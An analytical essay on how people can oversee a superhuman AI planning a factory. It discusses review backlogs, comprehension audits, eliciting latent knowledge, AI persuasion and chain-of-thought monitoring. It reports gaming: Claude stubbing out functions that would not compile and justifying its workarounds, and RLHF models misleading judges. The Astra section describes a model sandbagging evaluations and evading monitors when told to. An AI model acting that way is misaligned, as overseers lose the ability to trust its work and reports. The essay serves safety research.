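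Heath replaced the nearly perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had to learn from examples what to approve. The best run had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that rarely finishes its task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The low rate of intended behavior is also weak evidence against learned approval, because the run had about 1,500 training steps, compared with around a million in the original.

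### Giving operators part of the job

Operators could make some of the decisions themselves instead of approving the machine's. Another of Yudkowsky's principles, operator-looping, is that people should do any important part of the thinking they can, unless this would make the machine too slow to be useful. In the factory project, operators could choose the site, decide what the factory may release into the air, and test the finished medicine.

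This has an advantage over approval, because a tired operator can approve a bad site with one click, but choosing a site requires some thought. Some users of coding agents already work this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, 7 percent happened because people wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing a program.

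People can take over part of the thinking only if they can understand that part separately from the rest. Operators can set a limit on a gas they know to be harmful, but they can't take over the design of the reaction, which may be the most dangerous part. If the machine decides which parts to give them, it can also withhold the important ones.

### When the machine asks

A machine could also stop and ask whenever it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13 percent it asked about a vague request, and in 11 percent it asked for approval.

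This is useful only if the machine recognises when there is something to ask about. If it is confidently wrong, it will carry on without asking. Sun and colleagues collected 100 real programming sessions to test whether an AI monitor can spot decisions that the user ought to check. They used later objections from users to identify decisions that an agent had made without checking with them. In their example, an agent cleans up after a session in a way that may delete data the user wanted to keep. The agent may have seen no ambiguity, since deleting old files is a normal part of cleaning up.

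The machine also writes the question, so it can influence the result by selecting the options, without saying anything false. Suppose the operator must choose between two reactors, one cheaper and one quieter, and both rely on a gas that damages the ozone layer. She can make a sensible choice between them and still approve the gas. Operators could require the machine to list what all its options have in common, but in a design with thousands of parts, they would still depend on it to mention the features that matter.

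People may also answer questions they don't understand. If the machine asks whether a molecule should have one shape or another, the operator may only be guessing, but the record will still show that she agreed. She needs to be able to answer "I don't know", and the machine needs a safe way to respond, such as leaving the step undone. Otherwise, asking her only shifts responsibility from the machine to someone who can't judge the decision.

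Asking more questions doesn't solve these problems and makes careless answers more likely, as it did for the testers who had already seen 50 requests.

### What people add when they step in

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

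That is a reasonable reading, and it would be a sensible response to approval fatigue. But the interruptions show only what users noticed, and nobody knows how many mistakes they missed. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. These users knew something about the work that the agent didn't. The factory's operators could likewise supply facts about the site or explain their own wishes, but they couldn't provide missing context or corrections for most of the engineering.

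People also seem to be involved less often in harder work. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The exact figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see checks that customers made elsewhere.

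In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition does not specify how much the people directing the work must contribute.

At a checkpoint, operators of the factory project could restart a stalled program without understanding the design, but they would often need to understand it to notice a false result.

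## How fast can the work go if people must keep up with it?

Spotting a false result takes time, even for a knowledgeable operator. Suppose the machine designs 50 of the factory's parts a day, and the engineers can properly review 20. After 200 working days the design is complete, but the engineers have reviewed 4,000 parts and 6,000 are waiting. The project can wait another 300 days while they catch up, or the engineers can review all 50 parts each day, with 40 percent of the time they need for each one.

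In general, if work arrives at a rate *a* and people can review it at a lower rate *r*, the backlog after *t* days is

(*a* − *r*)*t*.

Suppose the AI produces *a* items per day and reviewers can properly check only *r*. To avoid a backlog, reviewers can spend only *r*/*a* of the proper time on each item. Operators can raise *r* by hiring more reviewers or lower *a* by slowing the AI. If they do neither, work waits or reviews become less thorough, and reviews can become less thorough without anyone deciding that they should.

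The machine must send parts more slowly than engineers can review them on average, because some parts take longer to review than others. In the simplest model of a queue, where items arrive at random and review times vary randomly, an item spends an average of 1/(*r* − *a*) days waiting and under review, where *r* is the number of items people can review per day and *a* is the number that arrive. If engineers can review 20 parts a day, the average is a fifth of a day when 15 arrive daily, a full day when 19 arrive, and ten days when 19.9 arrive. So people need some spare capacity to keep up, even though it looks like waste to anyone in a hurry.

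### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, one engineer used AI to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on it at once. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the change added about a million lines. The job took 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two of those days, and most of the rest were spent getting the new code to run and pass its tests.

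If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, she would need about 1,340 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work, to read as many lines as the Zig version had, and 2,500 hours to read the million new lines. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, so one minute's output would take her more than three hours to read. Even if the true reading rate were twice as high, she would still fall far behind.

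Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. If they had let Claude write the code and then read all of it, they would have finished in about five months at the assumed rate. That is less than half the time they would have needed by hand, but more than ten times as long as the job actually took.

Sumner read a lot of the code himself, next to the Zig original, but relied mainly on a test suite with over a million checks and on other copies of Claude that looked for errors. When an error kept recurring, he changed the instructions rather than the code. For example, when he asked Claude to get everything to compile, it began replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph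 of explanation. This way, one person can correct a recurring error across a thousand files, provided he notices it.

The new version introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. Sumner has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and there may be faults that nobody has found yet. This is still decent evidence that a project can move faster than people can read its work and turn out well. But Sumner had a working older version to compare with and tests that he trusted, and the factory's operators would have neither.

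One of the 19 faults would have been easy to miss at any reading speed. Both languages have a command that checks whether something is true while a program runs, and the two commands look almost the same. But the Rust command Claude chose is left out of the finished program, along with any work done inside the check, so the translation lost a necessary step. A reviewer who didn't know about this difference could have compared the two lines closely and still approved them.

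### Where the extra work goes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a public target in June 2025 for each engineer to use AI to double the number of their pull requests that went through. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

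The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it handled 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

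These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. People had commented on about 39 of the 100, and they now commented on about 65 of the 310. The number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. It looks as if people had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they either approved the extra work without comment or did not review it.

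After controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to completion.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps much of the earlier review had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and point out that the share of reversals doesn't reflect defects nobody has found yet. A low number of reversals would be even less reassuring for the factory, because people reverse only the mistakes they recognise.

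This was one company, with no limits on AI use and a boss who wanted more output, but the pattern in public projects looks similar. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them, although people may have reviewed some of these without recording it.

Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with later quarters at 224 organisations that publish AI code. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on code that showed signs of AI help, and 46 percent as many on code without such signs. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Three times the code with a little over a third of the comments per line gives about the same number of comments as before. These figures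 cover somewhat different groups of people, so the match may be partly luck, but it again suggests that human attention stayed about the same while the amount of code grew.

### Stopping until people can explain the work

Operators could limit how many lines or parts the machine produces each day, but people can read their daily quota without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which people must explain their work without AI help. These audits would tie the pace of the work to people's understanding.

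Auditors who know the organisation well would pick a piece of work and call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. No one would have to understand everything, but somebody present must understand each important aspect, and must have understood it when the team approved the work. If the team fails the audit, it would have to stop developing that piece and stop releasing anything that depends on it. A team that fails repeatedly could lose its authority to release anything, and might have to withdraw earlier releases.

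A fairly small number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a team doesn't understand a quarter of its work, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one example. If it doesn't understand 5 percent, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are poor at finding a single failure, so they would suit a laboratory that is gradually losing track of its own research better than a factory where one misunderstood part could be fatal.

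Nobody had tried such an audit when Bodkin and colleagues proposed it. They acknowledge that a company racing its competitors has reason to weaken the audits, and they think the strongest remedy would be a rule that binds those competitors too. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

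### Supervisors who get out of practice

So far, *r*, the rate at which people can review, has been a fixed number, but it may fall as they supervise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their sense of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most.

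Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents. Someone who leaves the work to an agent looks for evidence and reasons through problems less often. Most of what she approves is routine, so she gets used to approving quickly, as the tired testers of Claude Code did. When a rare failure requires slow, careful thought, she is out of practice and no longer knows the work in enough detail. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

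The evidence for lasting harm is still limited. Much of it comes from people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than from people who have supervised agents for years. Some of the better evidence comes from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a new set of programming tools understood the tools less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. This shows that AI can stop people from gaining a skill, which is slightly different from making them lose one they already have.

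One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only gives people pages to judge, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to follow and authorise a series of actions as they happen. That is clearly harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which suggests they have learned something.

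Cursory review can also lead to more cursory review. If developers train a system on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the system learns to write confident, simple plans that are easy to skim too.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between jobs, and write down their own view before they see the machine's output. They also recommend that nobody review work from which they stand to gain. Several of these remedies leave less time for review. If the factory's engineers spend one day in five on unaided work, their average falls from 20 parts a day to 16, and the machine has to slow down to match. Unaided work can keep up their ordinary chemistry and mechanics, but they can't practise designing parts that no engineer could design.

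### Predicting what the operator would say

Christiano proposes to shorten the queue by asking people much less often. He argues on Arbital that constant consultation soon becomes impractical because questions multiply. To settle one longer-term decision, an operator may need advice from other AI systems, and each of those systems may need to refer its own decisions to a person. If every decision raises three more, one question becomes 243 after five rounds.

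Christiano starts with a machine that is safe as long as it consults its operator. He then modifies it so that whenever the original would ask her something, the new machine asks only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts her answer and acts on the prediction. He claims the new machine will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original would have failed too. He also thinks most wrong predictions would do little harm, because a machine doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that its operator won't give an order that gets her killed.

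Yudkowsky accepted much of this but doubted that the predictions would be good enough when it mattered. He imagined a row of ten barrels that a person can look into and a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and she says "red" each time. The machine sensibly predicts "red" for the tenth, but it holds white balls. Her real answer matters most in cases like this, where a good predictor would be wrong.

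Small omissions can also add up. Suppose there is an important objection that the operator has a 1 percent chance of raising each time the machine consults her. The best guess on any one occasion is that she won't raise it. Over 300 consultations, a real operator would raise it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95,

but a machine that always acts on its best guess would never encounter it. The machine could instead draw its predicted answers at random, so that the objection comes up one time in a hundred. That works if the machine already knows what she might object to.

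Predicting her answers also removes the reason the off-switch game gave the machine to defer to her, because a predicted answer contains only what the machine already believes about her. If its model of her leaves out the ozone layer, so will every objection it predicts. And when a real question does reach her, she may not be able to follow it because she won't have seen the 99 before it.

Consulting the operator tests how well the machine predicts her answers. Suppose the machine makes 10,000 decisions based on its predictions, asks her about 100 of them chosen at random, and finds that it predicted all 100 answers correctly. She can then be 95 percent confident that it is wrong about fewer than roughly 3 percent of her answers, which still allows for nearly 300 mistakes. She would do better to answer the most important questions herself, but somebody has to identify them.

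Predicting an operator's answers doesn't help when she can't judge the plan. If she would have approved a harmful step because she didn't understand it, a system that accurately predicts her answer will approve the same step faster.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Slowing the AI down lets engineers inspect more parts of its plan, but it doesn't make them better at recognising a flaw. An extra month with the drawing of the air conditioner would not have helped its thirteenth-century readers. With a working air conditioner, some instruments and a few generations of experiments, they might have discovered why it produced cold air. Research can therefore help people evaluate a plan when more time to read it would not, but it takes far longer.

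A pivotal act can't take generations, because it must be finished before rivals catch up, which Yudkowsky roughly guesses would happen within two years. If an engineer needed a week to understand each of the factory's 10,000 parts, understanding them all would take about 200 years of work, or two years for 100 engineers. They would have no time left to study how the parts work together or to build the factory. This would be a serious problem, but a rich company could hire more engineers. If each part instead required a year of new research, the company would need 5,000 researchers for the same two years, even if they could divide the research neatly, which is rarely possible.

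Operators facing such a deadline have to weigh the risk that review removes against the risk that delay adds. Suppose the project starts with a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, each month of review removes a quarter of the remaining risk, and each month of delay adds a 1 percent risk of disaster from a rival. The first month of review removes 5 percentage points, the sixth about 1.2 and the seventh about 0.9, so they should stop after six months, with a risk of about 3.6 percent left in the project. But if they can't recognise the flaws at all, review removes no risk, and each month of it only adds to the risk from the rival.

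A company building the factory for profit can wait much longer, though it may not want to, because it would lose only money and perhaps its lead.

### Waiting for experiments

Operators might not have to slow the machine down themselves if the need for physical experiments already does. Sceptics about sudden breakthroughs in nanotechnology argue that nobody can predict how an entirely new kind of molecular machine will behave from data about other things, just as physicists had to build accelerators to learn how matter behaves at very high energies. Engineers can make reliable devices out of unpredictable processes, as when a pipe full of turbulent water feeds a steady tap, but for anything complicated they usually find such designs by trial and error. On this view, even a superhuman engineer has to build something, measure it and try again, and can go no faster than the laboratory work allows.

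People who expect faster progress reply that a much better reasoner could learn much more from existing measurements. Astronomers found out what the sun is made of from its light, without taking a sample. The machine also needs only one design that works, so it can stick to molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict. And it doesn't have to wait for each result before planning the next experiment, because it can test many versions at once or give the laboratory a procedure that covers what to do after each possible result.

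These replies make it plausible that the machine would need fewer rounds of experiments than people would, but they don't show that it could do without experiments. If the factory's design needs 50 rounds of two weeks each, the experiments take about two years, but they take only ten weeks if the machine can test enough versions at once to finish in five rounds. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because no such machine exists.

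Slow experiments also don't automatically give people time to read. A machine that kept writing at Claude's peak rate during a single two-week experiment would produce about 26 million lines. To get that time, operators would have to stop the machine from both designing and building while it waited for results. Experiments do provide measurements to compare with the machine's predictions. But a machine told to finish quickly has reason to choose the plan with the fewest experiments, so operators who want those measurements should make the experiments part of the task.

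## What would an explanation of the plan have to achieve?

Measurements can show operators that a stage went as the machine predicted, but not what the stage is for. To learn that, they could ask the machine to explain. A good teacher could have explained the air conditioner to its thirteenth-century readers by first teaching them the physics they lacked, and a machine might do the same for an engineer who can't follow a drawing. But the engineer would also have to tell a good explanation from one that only sounds good.

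Operators might want four different things from an explanation:

- It is true.
- It is complete on what matters, so it mentions everything that would change their decision.
- It describes the reasoning the machine actually used.
- It lets them predict the outcome, including in situations it doesn't mention.

Suppose the reaction at stage nine uses an unusual gas, and an operator asks why. The gas carries heat out of the reactor. Some of it will leak and damage the ozone layer. The machine chose it mainly because it can use the same gas again at stage ten. Here are three explanations it could give:

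| Explanation | True | Complete on what matters | Reasoning actually used | Lets her predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The gas carries heat out of the reactor." | Yes | No | No | Only inside the reactor |
| A full record of the machine's calculations, millions of lines long | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The gas is a sponge that soaks up heat, and leaks will thin the ozone layer." | Not literally | Yes | No | Yes |

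The sponge explanation is the most useful of these to her, although it is a simplification and leaves out the machine's real reason. People often understand a device well without knowing what its designer was thinking. But a plan also includes steps the machine hasn't taken yet, and the machine's reasons affect what it will do when circumstances change. If it tells her, truthfully, that this gas is the cheapest coolant, she will expect it to switch when the price doubles, but it won't, because it didn't choose the gas for its price.

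Operators can test whether an explanation helps them predict what will happen. They can choose a situation the explanation didn't cover, such as running the reactor at half pressure, write down what they expect, and try it if the trial is safe. They have no similar test for whether the explanation is complete, because they don't know what the machine left out.

### Thinking in the operators' concepts

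One of Yudkowsky's design principles for a limited machine is conceptual legibility. As far as possible, the machine should do its own thinking in concepts that have short descriptions in the operators' language. Operators could then look inside it and work out what a piece of its reasoning means.

He contrasts this with a machine that makes a plan no person could understand and then tries to explain it. Such a machine would send the operators text meant to put their brains into a state that its builders had defined as "understanding". He considers this obviously dangerous, because the text that best produces that state may not be the most informative.

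Suppose an operator rates explanations out of 10. The machine can produce 40 honest explanations that she would rate between 8 and 9, and a misleading one that she would rate 9.5. If it chooses at random among explanations she would rate at least 8, it chooses the misleading one about 2 percent of the time, but if it chooses the one she would rate highest, it chooses the misleading one every time.

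Arbital's list of open problems for task-directed AGI includes explaining things to programmers without putting them "inside an argmax" for how well the machine is explaining. An argmax picks the option with the highest score, and the programmers are inside it when the score is their own reaction to the explanation.

Approval of a plan raises the same problem as approval of an explanation. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky expects a machine that seeks approval to find a proposal that people would approve but that would kill them. Christiano is more optimistic about machines that predict what people would approve, but he agrees that something may go wrong if a machine optimises its plans so that people won't object to them. He thinks builders should never let a machine do this, and that they can avoid it more easily than Yudkowsky expects.

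Conceptual legibility avoids the danger only if builders don't reintroduce it in training. If they reward a machine when inspectors find its internals easy to read, it may learn to have internals that only seem readable. Yudkowsky also asks for reasonably short descriptions rather than the shortest possible, because pushing one quality to an extreme tends to push others to extremes too.

Another of his principles makes explanation harder. He doesn't want the machine to model other minds in detail, because a machine that can't predict people's reactions is worse at manipulating them. But it would also be worse at teaching them, because a teacher has to guess what a pupil has misunderstood. Under these principles, operators would have to learn most of what they need by inspecting the machine's thinking. Its thoughts would have to be unusually readable, but today's developers mostly let training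 determine which concepts a model uses.

### The diamond in the vault

An AI that thinks in unfamiliar concepts might still be able to answer questions about what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain why getting those answers is difficult. An AI operates the vault's many devices. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted videos they like.

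Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video could look just as good. But the predictor could hardly have got the video right without representing that something would happen to the camera, so the information people need is somewhere inside the predictor.

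Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for people to reject the plan. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra says they still expect to solve the problem if people can't understand how the diamond disappeared, as long as people can understand the outcome.

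Training a reporter on easy cases, in which people are confident of the answer, may not make it answer honestly in hard ones, because at least two kinds of reporter would do well on the easy cases.

A direct translator converts the information in the predictor into terms people use. For instance, the predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space. The translator would find the point where the diamond is and report whether it is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country.

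A human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer. It doesn't use most of the information in the predictor.

When people are right, both reporters give the same answers. If developers train on 10,000 questions and label every one correctly, both score 10,000, so the scores do not favour the honest reporter, the direct translator. If people mislabel 50 of the questions, the direct translator scores 9,950 and the human simulator still scores 10,000, because it reproduces their mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a plan fools people, which is when operators need help.

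Suppose refrigeration engineers in 1930 had a machine with an accurate model of upper-atmosphere chemistry, and they asked it whether their new gas would harm anyone outside the building. A direct translator would answer yes, while a human simulator would answer no, because that is what a competent engineer believed at the time.

This argument shows only that training could produce the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they count any plausible failure against a method. They also find it plausible at first sight that training would naturally produce honest reporting, since the predictor has already modeled the situation.

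Later proposals tried to make training favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards a reporter for giving more varied answers. If a real diamond and a fake would look identical on camera, the simulator answers "yes" to both, while the translator answers "yes" to the real one and "no" to the fake. But a reporter can also vary its answers by randomising its behaviour.

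Even an honest reporter would answer only the questions people ask. An operator who asks whether the reactor will stay cool would get a true answer, but she wouldn't learn whether the plan would damage the ozone layer. She would do better to ask whether the plan would harm anyone, because then she wouldn't have to guess how the harm would happen.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Operators could also try to learn the machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays at a superhuman level.

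AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, and searched for directions that are associated with AlphaZero's plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn it from examples.

A network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does, and an explanation based on that information wouldn't describe the reasoning AlphaZero used. So the researchers also shifted AlphaZero's internal numbers further in the directions that matched some strategic themes chess players already know. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes, which suggests that the directions influence its play. Because the test used familiar themes, it is only indirect evidence about the new concepts.

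Four grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated the new concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

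Each player solved 12 or 16 puzzles at a time, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the enemy king's defence. A grandmaster who had chosen a more natural bishop move called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations, and improved from zero to two correct answers out of four on that concept.

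The study was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same concept after studying. Even so, the study is decent evidence that a superhuman system can have knowledge that experts lack but can learn.

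The study by Schut and colleagues is weaker evidence of how much of such knowledge people can learn, because they discarded concepts that failed their teaching test. Chess also has fixed, known rules, and players can follow AlphaZero's calculations on a board. Operators might have to learn new physics before they could follow the equivalent calculations for the factory. Nobody trained AlphaZero to win the grandmasters' approval, so it was not rewarded for showing them misleading moves.

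### Convincing without being right

Developers often train language models on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This comes close to selecting whichever output people would rate highest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's judgement. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

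Real ratings are expensive, so the researchers trained the models on cheaper substitutes. For the stories, they used one reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and another that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded a model if its program passed the two simplest tests, since the students mostly relied on a few simple tests too. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved many more of the wrong answers:

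| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't trying less hard. Those programs had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so the students gave up reading them and relied on tests that the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often.

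In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by sounding convincing. The software also cut off some programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

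The reviewers reran one of the three setups with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. This time, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the tests with human readers. They don't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

I think they are right about that, but the flawed setup is uncomfortably close to the operators' position. A reward model rating arguments about a story it can't see is much like an operator rating explanations of parts she can't understand. The main difference is that the factory machine may well have the right answer, whereas the model making the arguments usually couldn't. Neither team tested the story setup closest to the factory, in which the model has the full text and its judge doesn't.

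AI systems can also be more convincing than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, it raised charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

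Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. People were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

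These people were discussing politics, and an engineer questioning a machine about a reactor, with time to check individual claims, might do better. The effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But that does little to help an operator who has to approve a reaction the same afternoon and can't rely on her feeling of having learned something.

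She could insist on short answers at a human pace, which removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. That would make her harder to overwhelm, but the AI would still be as persuasive as the debaters were, and it would be harder to tell her everything that matters about a reactor in 50 words than in 300.

### Reading the reasoning itself

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model does its thinking there, people can read the reasoning it used instead of trusting an account it wrote for them afterwards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

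In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning roughly that people and software can learn less from it about what the model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling this a "substantial decrease". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 percent on this kind of control, up from 16.1 percent for Sol.

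When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors in some tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, a plan as complicated as the factory's would be harder to conceal than a simple act of sabotage.

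These tests show what Astra can do when told to hide, but they don't measure how often it hides without instructions. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks for OpenAI's programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the monitoring relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that drop could simply be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

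Even a chain of thought that revealed everything would only give the factory's operators the millions of lines described in the second row of the first table. They would need to summarise these, probably with the help of another AI, and then ask whether the summary is true and complete.

### Do the best plans have short descriptions?

Operators could refuse any plan that the machine can't describe briefly in concepts they know. A simple count shows that this excludes nearly every possible design. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are at most

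50,000^1,000 ≈ 2^15,600

descriptions that are 1,000 words long. If each of the factory's 10,000 parts could be any of 1,000 types, the number of possible designs is

1,000^10,000 ≈ 2^99,700.

So fewer than one design in 2^84,000 could have a 1,000-word description of its own.

But nearly all of those designs are junk, and the best design isn't random. Machines that work tend to repeat parts and follow patterns, which allows a shorter description, just as a page of text can describe a wall of 10,000 bricks. The operator can also use a description that fits many designs, as long as all of them would be acceptable. For example, an enormous number of designs fit "a sealed factory that releases only water vapour and that a furnace can destroy", and she can judge that description without knowing how any of them work. She then has to find out whether the machine's design fits it.

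Some short descriptions are useless to her. For example, "the arrangement of parts with the highest yield" might identify a single design, but she still wouldn't know what else that design would do.

People can also make descriptions shorter by learning new concepts. If the thirteenth-century readers had known the missing physics, they could have understood the air conditioner from a paragraph. The best plan for the factory might have an equally short description in concepts that nobody has invented yet, and the AlphaZero study suggests that experts could learn at least some of them.

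But the best plan may not have a short description in *any* concepts. In the 1990s, the researcher Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a small circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it performed worse when he disabled certain components that had no apparent connection to its output. The design depended on physical quirks of one chip, and a complete explanation might have been little more than a list of those quirks.

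The chess study gives a rough idea of how much performance an AI would lose if people had to understand its plans. Before studying AlphaZero's concepts, the grandmasters chose its move in a quarter of the puzzles. If AlphaZero could play only the moves they would have chosen, it would have to play differently in the other three quarters. After they had studied the concepts, that share would fall to a little over half. These figures exaggerate the loss for chess as a whole, because the researchers picked positions that illustrated unfamiliar ideas. A different move may also be only slightly worse.

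For a bounded task, operators only need a plan that is good enough. If the factory has to make a million doses a year, a plan they can understand that yields 1.1 million meets the target, even if a plan they can't understand would yield three million. But if the best plan they can understand yields only 600,000, they can't meet the target while requiring that they understand the plan.

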